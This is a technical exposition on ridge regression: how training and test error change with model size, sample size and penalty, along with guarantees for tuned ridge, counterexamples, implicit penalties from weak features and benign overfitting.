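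Adding a feature lowers training error in two ways. While d is below n, it adds a direction in which the model can fit the training data, turning a zero singular value positive. It also enlarges the existing singular values. The squared singular values add up to the sum of the squared entries of X, which averages nd for isotropic features, so their mean over the n directions is d. Past the threshold, there are no more directions to add, but the mean keeps growing. A fixed λ therefore becomes smaller relative to the squared singular values, and training error keeps falling towards zero.

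The next table gives the large-sample training error for the running example with equally useful features, at the same penalties as before. With no features, training error is 1.25 in every column.

| Features used, d | No penalty | λ = 1 | λ = 10 | Tuned, λ = 500 − d | λ = 400 | λ = 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 1.03 | 1.01 | 1.21 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 1.18 |
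| 200 | 0 | 0.0002 | 0.011 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 1.12 |
| 400 | 0 | 0.00001 | 0.001 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 1.00 |

Between 0 and 400 features, 87% of the fall in training error comes before the threshold when λ = 10, but only 45% does when λ = 400. The λ = 400 curve is smooth and flattens gradually throughout, so a large penalty does not by itself split the fall into two visible stages.

A rough estimate explains why training error falls smoothly. Replacing every squared singular value with the mean, d, makes training error equal to the variance of the responses times [λ/(d + λ)]². For λ = 400 this gives 0.99, 0.80, 0.56 and 0.31 at the four sizes, close to the values in the table. The estimate doesn't depend on the number of examples, so it passes smoothly through d = n. It works because a large λ makes the differences between singular values unimportant. It fails badly for small penalties. With λ =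 10 and d = 50, it gives 0.03 instead of 0.58, because half of the squared singular values are still zero.

The table also shows that a well-chosen penalty can leave a small training error. With all 400 features, the tuned model's training error is 0.06, far below the noise variance of 0.25, so the model has fitted much of the noise.

Training error is also closely tied to test error, through the leave-one-out shortcut given earlier. For large isotropic samples the diagonal entries in it are all close to df(λ)/n, so, approximately,

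training error = test error × (1 − df(λ)/n)²

where, with c = d/n and ℓ = λ/n as before,

1 − df(λ)/n = ½[1 − ℓ − c + √((1 + ℓ + c)² − 4c)]

With λ = 1 and d = 100, the second factor is about 0.009, so a test error of 5.53 corresponds to a training error of 0.05. The first factor peaks at the threshold, but the second is so small there that the training curve has no bump.

The training curve alone would therefore give little warning of a peak in test error. Sonthalia, Li and Gu (2023), in *Under-Parameterized Double Descent for Ridge Regularized Least Squares Denoising of Data*, met the same difficulty in a different problem, where the noise is in the inputs and test error peaks before the threshold. They derived a formula for the training error and looked for a sign of the peak in it, but noticed only a weak correlation with a local minimum of the training curve's third derivative.

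### What does produce two stages

Training error falls in two stages when the features have two very different strengths and the penalty lies between them. In this example, n is still 100 and λ = 10. The first 20 features have variance 1 and share a total signal of 1, all later features have variance 0.01 and carry no signal, and the noise variance is 0.25.

| Features used, d | Training error, no penalty | Training error, λ = 10 | Test error, λ = 10 |
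|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| 200 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| 500 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.34 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.36 |
| 5,000 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.45 |

Each strong feature's column of X has a squared length of about 100, ten times λ, so the penalty shrinks its coefficient only slightly. By d = 20 the model has fitted nearly all the signal, and the residuals are mostly noise.

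A weak feature's column has a squared length of about 1, a tenth of λ. When the feature adds a new direction, the model still leaves about 83% of the squared residual in that direction. The next 80 features therefore lower training error by less than 0.03, with no noticeable change at the threshold d = 100. Without a penalty, the same 80 features would remove all of the remaining training error, because whether least squares can fit the data exactly does not depend on the features' scale.

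Training error falls a second time as the number of weak features grows. Each weak feature adds about 0.01 to every diagonal entry of XXᵀ. Once the weak features far outnumber the examples, their off-diagonal contributions largely cancel, so together they add nearly the same amount to every squared singular value. That amount is their summed variance, which reaches λ = 10 near d = 1,000. At that point, the directions that the strong features do not cover keep only about a quarter of their squared residual. On the strong features, the same addition works much like an extra penalty. Test error hardly changes from d = 20 to d = 1,000, even though training error drops by more than two thirds.

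On a logarithmic axis for model size, training error appears to fall in two stages, with a steep fall, a near-plateau from about 20 to 200 features, and a second fall centred somewhat below 1,000. An ordinary axis shows only a sharp bend at d = 20 followed by a long decline, because each added weak feature reduces the error by less than the one before. The reduction is about 0.0003 per feature between 20 and 100 features, and about 0.0001 between 500 and 1,000. The height of the plateau depends on how much of the response the strong features leave unexplained. With a noise variance of 1, training error starts at 2.0 and the plateau is at about 0.8, which makes the second fall much easier to see.

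Training error falls in two stages only if several conditions hold. There must be fewer strong features than examples, or the strong features would fit the data by themselves. The weak features must come later and be numerous enough for their summed variance to exceed λ. And λ must lie well inside the gap between the two column sizes, here 1 and 100. At λ = 0.1, training error falls from d = 20 almost as it does without a penalty, reaching about 0.03 at d = 100. At λ = 400, the strong features reduce it only to 0.84, and the second fall does not come until d is around 40,000. If the variances decline gradually, there is no gap, and the two falls should merge into one long decline. The two-stage curve is therefore a special case. A large penalty is not enough to produce it and, as λ = 10 shows here, is not strictly necessary.

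Two papers use similar descriptions for curves that plot test error against training time or penalty, rather than training error against model size. In *Model, sample, and epoch-wise descents*, Bodin and Macris (2021) report a "two-steps descent structure" in test error over training time. They use a random-feature model, which is linear regression on fixed random transformations of the inputs, and the effect appears when the model has far more features than examples. Their target is a noisy linear function, with three examples per input dimension and a penalty of 0.001n on the scale used here. They note that training error shows no such steps. *Regularization-wise double descent* reports repeated dips in test error as the penalty changes at a fixed model size. In a two-layer network, the paper removes the extra dip by giving each layer its own penalty.

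*Understanding the double descent curve in Machine Learning* plots training loss against the number of random features for 3,000 images of handwritten digits, at increasing penalties. The accompanying text reports that stronger penalties raise training error, but it does not mention a plateau or a second fall.

### Training error and the penalised objective

Some papers use the name "training error" for the whole quantity that ridge regression minimises, including the penalty. Divided by n, its minimum is

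(λ/n) yᵀ(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹y

which has one inverse where training error has two. In the running example with λ = 400, it is 1.11, 1.00, 0.82 and 0.60 at the four sizes. With all 400 features, that is almost twice the training error of 0.31.

Adding a feature can never raise the minimum of the objective, because the old coefficients are still available with the new one set to zero. It can raise training error, however, because a smaller penalty can offset larger residuals. Suppose two examples have responses 10 and −0.5, and λ = 1. A single feature with values 3 and 0 gets the coefficient 3, which leaves residuals of 1 and −0.5 and a training error of 0.625. Adding a second feature with the value 1 for both examples raises training error to 0.749, while the objective falls. Such increases depend on how the new feature happens to line up with the residuals, and they disappear in the averages in the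 tables above.

In *The generalization error of random features regression*, Mei and Montanari (2020) plot the full objective, which they label the regularised training error. Their simulation fits a noisy linear function with 300 examples and 100 input dimensions under a small penalty. The objective falls steadily with model size and is close to zero once there are more features than examples. The penalty term alone rises up to the threshold, then falls and settles at a constant. They interpret this term as a measure of the model's complexity, so on their reading complexity declines in the second descent even though the number of parameters keeps growing.

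Bodin and Macris also include the penalty in their "training error", and warn that it can therefore exceed test error. But Dabo and Bigot (2026), in *High-dimensional ridge regression with random features for non-identically distributed data*, define training risk from the residuals alone, as here. They extend the large-sample formulas to examples whose features have different variances, and show that for some patterns of variance the training risk is the same as for identically distributed data.

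### Fixed and rescaled penalties

Training error goes to zero in very large models only if the penalty stays fixed while the singular values grow. Many authors prevent that growth by dividing every feature by √d, which makes the squared singular values average 1 at every model size instead of d. Using these scaled features with a penalty of λ gives exactly the same predictions as using the original features with a penalty of λd, which grows with the model.

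Training error then levels off above zero. For a very large number of isotropic features with a fixed total signal, all the rescaled squared singular values approach 1, and training error approaches the variance of the responses times [λ/(1 + λ)]². In the running example, a rescaled penalty of 4 matches the fixed penalty of 400 at d = 100. The two curves separate on both sides of that size:

| Features used, d | Fixed penalty, λ = 400 | Rescaled penalty, λ = 4d |
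|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.01 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 200 | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| 400 | 0.31 | 0.76 |

Two plots labelled "ridge, constant λ" can therefore show quite different training curves, so one has to check how the features are scaled before comparing them. Mei and Montanari leave the features unscaled but multiply the penalty by the number of features, so theirs is the rescaled case. In the simulation above, the penalty on the scale used here is 0.003 times the number of features. Mei and Montanari chose this form because, as the number of features grows, the model then approximates kernel ridge regression, which works directly with a fixed matrix of similarities between examples. Bodin and Macris divide both the features and the penalty so that the two changes cancel, which makes their penalty effectively fixed.

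### Random Fourier features on real images

*A Random Matrix Analysis of Random Fourier Features* (Liao, Couillet and Mahoney, 2020) derives the training error for a fixed penalty on data that are far from isotropic. The model multiplies each input by N random Gaussian weight vectors and uses the cosine and sine of each result as features. The model size is therefore d = 2N, and the interpolation threshold is at 2N = n. The paper minimises the average squared error plus a penalty, so the values of λ below are the paper's values multiplied by n to match the scale used here.

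Liao and colleagues start from the same expression for training error, with two inverses and λ² in front. It is difficult to evaluate because XXᵀ depends on the random weights. If the training set is fixed and N grows without limit, XXᵀ/N approaches the Gaussian kernel matrix, whose entries measure how close each pair of inputs is. Older analyses substitute that matrix for XXᵀ/N. Liao and colleagues show that this substitution is wrong when N, n and the number of input dimensions are comparable, because small errors in the n² entries can add up to a large error in the matrix as a whole.

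Their theorem corrects the kernel by splitting it into a cosine part and a sine part and dividing each by one plus a correction. The corrections depend on the corrected kernel matrix, so one solves for them by repeated substitution. A second term accounts for the difference between the average of a square and the square of an average. The training error is exact in the limit where all three sizes grow in proportion. The theorem needs almost no assumptions about the training data beyond a suitable normalisation, since only the weights are random.

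Liao and colleagues conclude from this formula that training error falls as the number of features grows at any fixed positive λ, rises with λ at any fixed ratio of features to examples, and tends to zero when features vastly outnumber examples. All three properties also hold in the isotropic case.

They tested the formula on 1,000 images of 3s and 7s from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with N = 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,000. The formula matches the measured training errors, averaged over 30 draws of the weights, almost perfectly across the range of penalties. The uncorrected kernel gives values far from the measured ones, especially when N is smaller than n. The theory also closely fits training and test errors on images of clothing and of digits in the Kannada script.

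As λ goes to zero at the threshold, the theory predicts that training error falls to zero while test error grows without bound. Liao and colleagues trace this to a factor that grows like 1/λ and appears in both formulas. A λ² in the training error formula cancels this factor, but nothing cancels it in the test error formula unless the test inputs are almost copies of the training inputs. To show this, they trained on 1,024 images with N = 512, which is at the threshold, and tested on the training images with random noise added. With small penalties, test error stayed close to zero, like training error, until the average squared length of the added noise exceeded λ/n, a very short distance from the training inputs. Beyond that point, test error grew in proportion to the squared length.

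The test curves on 500 images of 3s and 7s cover four penalties, equal to 0.00005, 0.5, 100 and 5,000 on the present scale. The two smaller penalties give double descent with a sharp peak at 2N = n, while the two larger ones give smooth curves that only fall. The best penalty was about 100. For comparison, the mean squared singular value is exactly N, which is 250 at the threshold, because the squared cosine and sine of the same number add up to 1. In these experiments, test error at every fixed penalty was lowest beyond the threshold, and the lowest error overall came from combining a very large number of features with a penalty well above zero.

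For any fixed λ, the test-error formula approaches that of Gaussian kernel regression without a penalty as N grows indefinitely. A fixed penalty that removes the peak at 2N = n therefore eventually stops affecting the predictions, and only a penalty that grows with N continues to regularise the model.

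## When tuned ridge guarantees that larger models are no worse

In the running example with equally useful features, tuned ridge improved at every model size. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that this always happens for a class of problems with isotropic Gaussian features. Their theorems concern expected test error and hold for every finite n and d.

Two of the theorems show that, when a model includes every relevant feature, adding one training example never raises the expected test error of tuned ridge, or of ridge with any fixed penalty above the tuned one. Another theorem covers model size. The response depends on p features, and the model uses only a random projection of them onto d perpendicular directions. With n fixed, the expected test error of tuned ridge never rises as d grows towards p. The running example, where the features are equally useful, has the same expected error as this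 model.

### More data

When the model includes every relevant feature, the tuned penalty is dσ²/‖β‖², which doesn't depend on n. The table uses d = 100, a noise variance σ² of 0.25 and a total signal ‖β‖² of 1, so the tuned penalty is 25. The ridgeless column is exact, and the others are large-sample values.

| Training examples, n | No penalty | λ = 12.5 | Tuned, λ = 25 | λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
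| 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 50 | 1.01 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| 90 | 2.85 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| 100 | unbounded | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| 110 | 3.03 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| 200 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.51 |

A new example adds a row to X, and no singular value falls when a matrix gains a row. So the error cannot rise if the expected error from each direction, (λ²τ² + σ²γ²)/(γ² + λ)², gets smaller as γ grows. Here τ² is the mean squared coefficient, ‖β‖²/d. The derivative of this expression with respect to γ² has the sign of

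σ²(λ − γ²) − 2τ²λ²

which is never positive once λ is at least σ²/(2τ²). That is half the tuned penalty, so the argument covers somewhat more than the theorem states, including the column for λ = 12.5. With a smaller penalty, a weak direction can do more harm as its singular value grows from zero, and the proof breaks down.

### The proof for larger models

Write θ for the full vector of p coefficients. The effective noise variance s² is now σ² + (1 − d/p)‖θ‖². (The paper writes σ̃² for s².) The projection is random, so the coefficient along any direction of the model has the same expected square, τ² = ‖θ‖²/p. Averaging over directions gives

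test error = s² + E Σⱼ (λ²τ² + s²γⱼ²)/(γⱼ² + λ)²

where E denotes the average over training sets and the sum runs over the d directions of the model. As before, each term is smallest at the same penalty,

λ = s²/τ² = ps²/‖θ‖²

and substituting this value leaves

test error = s²(1 + E Σⱼ 1/(γⱼ² + λ))

The published conference version still has an error in the lemma that gives this penalty. The printed formula, p²s²/(d‖θ‖²), is too large by a factor of p/d because one step divides the squared length of the projected coefficients by p, although they have only d components. The correct penalty falls by exactly 1 with each added direction, rather than staying constant for all d as stated in the lemma, so it is 500 − d in the running example. At d = 100 the printed formula gives 1,600 instead of 400, and a test error of 1.23 instead of 1.21. The published proof also pads the list of singular values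 with zeros up to the larger of n and d, which counts too many directions when d is below n. The theorem still holds after both corrections.

When the model grows by one direction, the data matrix X gains a column z, and XXᵀ becomes XXᵀ + zzᵀ. Adding zzᵀ cannot lower wᵀXXᵀw for any vector w, so none of the singular values, taken in order, can fall. By the interlacing theorem for singular values, each new value also lies between two neighbouring old ones, but the proof only requires that none of them fall.

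To compare the two models, rewrite the error from one direction, s²/(γ² + λ), as

1/(1/τ² + γ²/s²)

For the directions already in the model, this expression gets smaller, because s² has fallen and γ has not. The new direction adds a term of its own, which is at most τ². But the s² at the front of the formula has fallen by exactly τ², because the model now includes the signal in the new direction, so the total cannot rise.

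Adding a feature may reduce test error only slightly. When the running example goes from 100 to 101 features, the effective noise falls by 0.0025 but the error from estimating coefficients rises by about 0.0021, so test error falls by only 0.0004.

The proof uses tuning to limit each direction's error to at most τ². Without a penalty there is no such limit. The singular values still interlace, but raising one slightly above zero can greatly increase the error, so interlacing no longer proves that larger models are no worse. A fixed penalty also works, by the same derivative argument, if it is at least half the tuned value at every model size. In the running example, this guarantees that the error never rises with model size for any fixed λ of 250 or more, a little above the threshold of 200 found by direct calculation.

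### Why the result is not trivial

A larger model can represent everything a smaller one can by setting the new coefficients to zero, but that alone does not guarantee that it will do at least as well with a well-chosen penalty. Ridge estimates its coefficients from n examples and shrinks every direction by one rule, so no value of λ sets the new feature's coefficient to zero and leaves the others as they were. The ridgeless models in the running example are nested in the same way, and their error still grows without limit as d approaches n.

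A better shortcut is to treat the coefficients as independent random draws with mean zero and equal variance. If the coefficients and the noise are Gaussian, suitably tuned ridge is the Bayes-optimal estimator, a result restated in *Beyond weak convergence of signed spectral measures* (2026). Without the Gaussian assumption, it still gives the best predictions among those that are linear in the responses. Adding an example or feature therefore cannot raise its average error, because the optimal method does at least as well as one that ignores the addition.

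Nakkiran and colleagues object that arguments of this kind cover only the average over coefficient vectors or the worst case, whereas their theorems hold for each fixed vector. They note that some methods with the best possible worst-case error get worse on a given problem with more data.

The objection is right in general, but it does not apply here because the problem is symmetric. With isotropic Gaussian features and random projections, the expected error of ridge depends on the coefficient vector only through its length, so the expected error for any one vector equals the average over all vectors of that length. This makes the guarantee less surprising, and it also explains why the guarantee is fragile, since it relies on the problem having no preferred direction.

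### Features that differ in usefulness

The same algebra shows what happens when the features are isotropic but the analyst adds them in a chosen order. Let τ² now be the mean squared coefficient of the features in the model. Tuned test error is the error of always predicting zero minus the expected sum, over directions, of

τ⁴γ²/(s² + τ²γ²)

which is the improvement each direction brings. It grows with τ² and γ and shrinks as s² grows. So a larger model is guaranteed to be no worse whenever the new feature's squared coefficient is at least the mean of those already included. Adding the least useful features first keeps the guarantee all the way to p. Adding the most useful first loses it at the second feature. Losing the guarantee doesn't mean that error rises at once: in the ordered version of the running example it keeps falling until d = 14.

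Hastie and colleagues prove that, in the large-sample limit with isotropic features, tuned ridge has lower error than the ridgeless solution at every ratio of features to examples and every signal-to-noise ratio, whether or not the model omits relevant features. This result compares the two methods at the same model size, so it does not show whether larger models have lower error. In their model with omitted features, the error of tuned ridge starts to rise near d = n as features are added. Each new feature in that model is less useful than the average of those before it.

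Where the theorem applies, it guarantees that total error does not rise as the model grows, but variance still can. In the running example, the tuned model's variance rises to about 0.056 near d = 290 and falls to 0.043 at d = 400, while test error declines throughout. Lin and Dobriban prove that variance can rise and then fall under a tuned penalty in a broad range of settings, working in the large-sample limit and allowing some non-Gaussian data.

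### More data can hurt: a counterexample with two features

Tuned ridge can get worse with more data when the features are not Gaussian and the noise level varies between examples. Nakkiran and colleagues show this with a two-coefficient model. With probability 0.98, an example has features (1, 0) and response exactly 1. With probability 0.02, it has features (0, 1) and a response of 20 or −20, equally likely. The best prediction is linear in the features, with coefficients 1 and 0, so the model is correctly specified. The test error of this prediction is 0.02 × 400 = 8, all from noise in the rare examples.

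With one training example, ridge sets the coefficient of the feature that appeared to its response divided by 1 + λ, and the other coefficient to zero. Averaging over the possible examples gives

test error = 8 + 0.0196 + (0.9604λ² + 0.16)/(1 + λ)²

The 0.0196 comes from samples that contain only a rare example, so the model learns nothing about the first coefficient. The error is smallest at λ = 400/2401, or about 0.167, where it is just below 8.157.

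With two examples, both are common with probability 0.9604, exactly one is rare with probability 0.0392, and both are rare with probability 0.0004. The best penalty, computed numerically in the paper, is now about 0.643, and the error is just above 8.179.

| Source of error | One example, λ = 0.167 | Two examples, λ = 0.643 |
|---|---|---|
| Unavoidable noise in new responses | 8 | 8 |
| Noise in the second coefficient | 0.1176 | 0.1172 |
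| Shrinkage of the first coefficient | 0.0196 | 0.0615 |
| No common example in the sample | 0.0196 | 0.0004 |
| Total | 8.1568 | 8.1791 |

The second example nearly doubles the chance that the fit includes a rare, noisy response. Limiting the effect of that noise requires a penalty almost four times as large, which also shrinks the first coefficient, although the data determine it perfectly. The extra shrinkage adds about 0.042 to the error, more than twice the 0.019 removed by having a common example in the sample more often. The resulting rise is about 14% of the avoidable error, and it is temporary, since the error tends to 8 as the sample grows.

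The result can still fail when the penalty is allowed to depend on which features appear in the sample. In a variant from the paper, both kinds of example are equally likely and the noisy responses are 10 or −10. With one example, the analyst can use no penalty if the clean feature appears and an infinite one if the noisy feature does, which gives an average avoidable error of 0.25. With two examples, both features appear half the time, and the analyst must then use one penalty for both, so the average rises to about 0.37.

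In both examples, one coefficient needs heavy shrinkage and the other needs none, which breaks the symmetry that the theorems rely on. A separate penalty for each feature would solve the problem, but the method would no longer be ordinary ridge regression.

### Correlated features

Most real features are correlated or differ in variance. If they are Gaussian with a known covariance matrix Σ, a modified penalty restores the guarantee for more data. Replacing λ‖β‖² with λβᵀΣβ is equivalent to making the features isotropic and then using ordinary ridge, so the original theorem applies. (The paper states this result with Σ⁻¹, but the change of variables in its proof gives Σ.) Since Σ depends only on the features, an analyst could estimate it from unlabelled examples.

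For correlated Gaussian features, Nakkiran and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that more data never makes ridge worse when the ordinary penalty is tuned. The proof for isotropic features does not carry over because the tuned penalty now changes with n. They derive a condition that would imply the conjecture and check that condition numerically in many cases. In one of their examples, half of the 30 features have variance 10 and half have variance 1, and the signal is almost entirely in the lower-variance half. Ridgeless error peaks near n = 15 and again at n = 30, but tuned error falls throughout.

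If the coefficients are random and have no preferred direction, the argument from Bayes-optimality works for any feature covariance and any finite n, so more data cannot raise the average error. Dobriban and Wager had found that the tuned penalty in this case, dσ²/‖β‖² on the scale used here, doesn't depend on the covariance. The problem is harder when the coefficient vector is fixed, because it may line up with the high-variance or the low-variance directions of the features.

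Patil and Du (2023), in *Generalized equivalences between subsampling and ridge regularization*, settle the conjecture in the limit where n and d grow in proportion. Their theorem covers general covariances if the variances stay within fixed positive bounds, and it doesn't require the response to be a linear function of the features. It does require the signal-to-noise ratio to stay constant as d/n changes.

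They reach this result by an indirect route, because tuned error has no closed formula in general. Take every subset of k training examples, fit the ridgeless solution to each, and average the fits. In the large-sample limit this average has the same test error as ridge regression on all n examples with a certain penalty. For isotropic features, their equations reduce to

λ = (n − k)(d − k)/k

for k up to the smaller of n and d. With n = d = 100, a penalty of 400 corresponds to k ≈ 17, which is also the effective number of degrees of freedom found earlier for that penalty. Fitting to small subsets and averaging is thus another way to regularise, and choosing the best λ amounts to choosing the best k. The effect of more data is now easy to follow. Every old value of k is still available, and for a given k the average runs over more subsets and has a lower error. The best error therefore cannot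 rise.

The conjecture is apparently still open for finite samples of correlated Gaussian features, as no proof or counterexample seems to have appeared since. The two-feature example doesn't refute it, because its features are not Gaussian and its noise is uneven.

Patil and Du prove that tuned error rises with the ratio of features to examples, but they hold the total signal in the model constant, so extra features only spread it more thinly. This is consistent with the guarantee for random projections, where each extra feature also turns some of the effective noise into usable signal. Patil and Du's result therefore supports the claim that more data doesn't make tuned ridge worse when features are correlated, but it doesn't show the same for larger models.

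Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, extend the large-sample result to test data from a different distribution than the training data. The penalty must then be optimal for the test distribution. That penalty may be hard to find in practice and can be negative. They also prove a partial converse, that error can both rise and fall as the ratio increases when the penalty is badly tuned.

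Even when error under ridge is monotone, a shrinkage rule that treats high-variance and low-variance directions differently may do better if the features are correlated. *Beyond weak convergence of signed spectral measures* gives a condition under which ridge stays optimal in large samples. The squared coefficients must have the same average size in high-variance directions as in low-variance ones, leaving aside directions in which the features don't vary at all. Random coefficients with no preferred direction satisfy this condition.

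### Peaks away from the threshold

All the guarantees so far put the noise in the responses. With noise in the inputs, as in the denoising problem mentioned earlier, test error can peak below the threshold, and a fixed penalty may not remove the peak. Li and Sonthalia (2023), in *Least Squares Regression Can Exhibit Under-Parameterized Double Descent*, study inputs that consist of a signal along one direction plus Gaussian noise in every coordinate. The responses depend only on the clean signal. With the number of features and the penalty both fixed, they prove that test error has a local maximum as n varies. If the input noise is rescaled to variance 1 per coordinate, the maximum is at

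n = d + λ

Their simulations with 1,000 features match the formula. On this scale, their three penalties of 10, 1,000 and 4,000 put the peak at 1,010, 2,000 and 5,000 examples.

They attribute the peak to how the penalty changes the alignment between the responses and the singular directions of the data. The peak's position is also linked to ordinary ridge regression through the noise multiplier Σγ²/(γ² + λ)², which peaks at d = n + λ when n is fixed. Swapping n and d leaves the multiplier unchanged, so for fixed d it peaks at n = d + λ. When d is large, their formula for test error becomes proportional to one plus this multiplier. In ordinary ridge regression, falling bias offsets the bump once λ reaches half its tuned value. In the denoising problem, the training signal strengthens with n and the bias is negligible, so nothing offsets the bump.

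Even so, a stronger penalty makes the peak much smaller. At λ = 10, the formula gives a peak about 5.5 times as high as the error when examples far outnumber features. The peak is only 21% above that error at λ = 1,000 and 6% above it at λ = 4,000. Li and Sonthalia also vary d with n fixed, which is the comparison that matters for model size, and there a large penalty removes the peak in test error. The length of the coefficient vector still peaks, so a peak in length need not mean a peak in error.

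Their other example has no penalty and noise only in the responses. A share π of the training inputs are ordinary isotropic vectors, and the rest all lie along one fixed direction. The peak comes at d = πn because only the ordinary inputs give information about most directions. The effective sample size for those directions is therefore πn, and the fit becomes unstable when d reaches that number.

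Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *The Zero Pattern of a Design Matrix Drives Multiple Descent*, generalise this idea. If some examples do not vary in some directions, different parts of the data matrix can become unstable at different ratios of features to examples, and the error curve then has several peaks. They predict where the peaks fall from the pattern of zeros in a table of how much each example varies in each direction. Such patterns can arise in practice. Data augmentation, which adds altered copies of each training example, produced extra peaks in their simulation with 100 examples and five copies of each. Pooling gene-expression data with synthetic samples from a generative model gave two peaks.

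As Huang and colleagues point out, earlier proofs that tuning removes the peak assume identically distributed examples whose features vary in every direction. Huang and colleagues' own theorems let the penalty shrink to zero, so they don't establish how a tuned penalty would affect the extra peaks. When the coefficients have no preferred direction and the noise is independent with equal variance, the Bayes-optimality argument also applies, so adding examples cannot raise the average error of tuned ridge on a fixed test distribution, whatever the pattern of zeros. No comparable guarantee is known for a fixed coefficient vector.

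## When the best penalty is small, zero or negative

The guarantees for tuned ridge do not determine how large the tuned penalty is. In the running example it lies between 100 and 500. But some models with far more features than examples predict best with no penalty or a negative one, because their weak features already have the effect of a penalty.

### How weak features act as a penalty

Suppose a model has a few strong features, which vary a lot, and q weak ones, each with a small variance v. Let the matrices S and W hold the strong and weak columns of X, so that XXᵀ = SSᵀ + WWᵀ. Each diagonal entry of WWᵀ is about qv, while the terms in each off-diagonal entry largely cancel, leaving a sum of order v√q. The eigenvalues of WWᵀ lie roughly between v(√q − √n)² and v(√q + √n)². When q is much larger than n, they are all close to qv, so WWᵀ is nearly qv times the identity matrix.

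The ridgeless coefficients of the strong features are then

Sᵀ(SSᵀ + WWᵀ)⁻¹y ≈ Sᵀ(SSᵀ + qvI)⁻¹y

The right-hand side is the ridge solution for the strong features alone, with a penalty equal to the sum of the weak features' variances. On the training examples, the weak features fit whatever the strong ones leave unexplained, so the overall fit is exact. On a new example, the weak features' values are unrelated to their values in the training set, so their contributions largely cancel.

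Kobak, Lomond and Sanchez (2020), in *The Optimal Ridge Penalty for Real-world High-dimensional Data*, prove that if q random features of variance λ/q are added to any linear model, the minimum-norm solution gives the same predictions and the same coefficients on the original features as ridge regression with penalty λ, in the limit as q grows without bound. In their simulation with 64 examples and 50 features, the best penalty was 31. Adding random features with a total variance of 31 first increased the error as the feature count approached 64, but with about 200 random features the error was very close to that of the best ridge model.

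### The effective penalty κ

For a finite number of features of any strength, a single number κ describes the combined shrinkage. Write sᵢ for the variance of feature i (unrelated to the effective noise variance s²). If the features are correlated, sᵢ is the variance along the i-th principal component. Then κ is the positive solution of

n = Σᵢ sᵢ/(sᵢ + κ) + λ/κ

Each term sᵢ/(sᵢ + κ) is the share of coefficient i that the fit recovers on average. Without a penalty the shares add up to n, so the model has a budget of n to divide among its features. For a feature much weaker than κ, the share is about sᵢ/κ. The weak features can therefore move into the last term, which becomes (λ + their summed variance)/κ, and this is the implicit penalty again. (κ is measured per example, so nκ is the quantity comparable with λ.)

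Test error follows from κ:

test error = [σ² + Σᵢ sᵢβᵢ²κ²/(sᵢ + κ)²] / (1 − L/n), where L = Σᵢ [sᵢ/(sᵢ + κ)]²

In *Dimension free ridge regression*, Cheng and Montanari (2024) prove that the bias and variance expressions behind this formula are accurate to within a small percentage under fairly general conditions, even with infinitely many features.

The earlier example, in which training error falls in two stages, has 100 training examples and noise variance 0.25. Its 20 strong features have variance 1 and share a signal of 1, while its weak features have variance 0.01 and carry no signal. With 5,000 features in total, the 4,980 weak ones have a summed variance of 49.8. Without a penalty, κ is 0.561. The fit recovers 64% of each strong coefficient, which uses 12.8 of the budget of 100, and the weak features use the other 87.2. Dropping the weak features and using a ridge penalty of 49.8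 gives nearly the same κ, 0.571.

The test error is 0.42, of which 0.25 is unavoidable noise, 0.143 is bias and 0.027 is variance. Although the model fits every noisy response exactly, fitting the noise adds only about a tenth of the noise variance to the test error.

### Benign overfitting

Overfitting is benign when a model fits noisy data exactly and still predicts almost as well as possible. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out which feature variances allow this for the ridgeless solution. Sort the variances from largest to smallest and define two effective ranks for the features after the k-th:

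r_k = (Σ_{i>k} sᵢ)/s_{k+1} and R_k = (Σ_{i>k} sᵢ)²/Σ_{i>k} sᵢ²

Both equal the number of remaining features if those features have equal variance, and both are smaller if a few dominate. Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least a certain constant times n. This is the point where the strong features end and the weak ones begin. Up to constant factors, the fitted noise then adds σ²(k*/n + n/R_{k*}) to the test error. Overfitting is benign if three ratios go to zero as n grows:

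- r₀/n, so that the total variance is small enough for the signal to survive the implicit shrinkage
- k*/n, so that there are few strong features per example
- n/R_{k*}, so that the noise spreads over many more weak directions than there are examples

In the example with 5,000 features, the first ratio is 0.70, so the bias is large. The second is 0.2 and the third is 0.02, so the noise does very little harm.

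These conditions are hard to meet. If the variances fall as i⁻ᵃ with a above 1, then r_k is about k/(a − 1), so k* grows in proportion to n and the second ratio does not tend to zero. For a fixed, infinite list of features whose variances are i⁻ᵃ divided by a power of log i, Bartlett and colleagues show that overfitting is benign only if a is exactly 1 and the power is above 1, so that the variances fall just fast enough for their sum to be finite. Overfitting can be benign in many more cases when the list is finite and grows with n. For example, it is benign when the strong features' variances decay exponentially and a small equal variance is added to every feature, provided that the number of features far exceeds n and the added variances sum to much less than n, but not to an exponentially small amount.

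Tsigler and Bartlett (2020), in *Benign overfitting in ridge regression*, added the bias and the explicit penalty. Let T be the summed variance of the features after the k-th. Up to constant factors,

- variance = σ²[k/n + nΣ_{i>k} sᵢ²/(λ + T)²]
- squared bias = Σ_{i>k} sᵢβᵢ² + [(λ + T)/n]² Σ_{i≤k} βᵢ²/sᵢ

The explicit penalty λ and the implicit penalty T appear only as a sum. The model loses all the signal in the weak features, and on the strong features it behaves like ridge regression with penalty λ + T. Prediction is good if all four terms are small. The result requires the n eigenvalues of WWᵀ + λI to be within a constant factor of one another, which is the near-identity property derived above.

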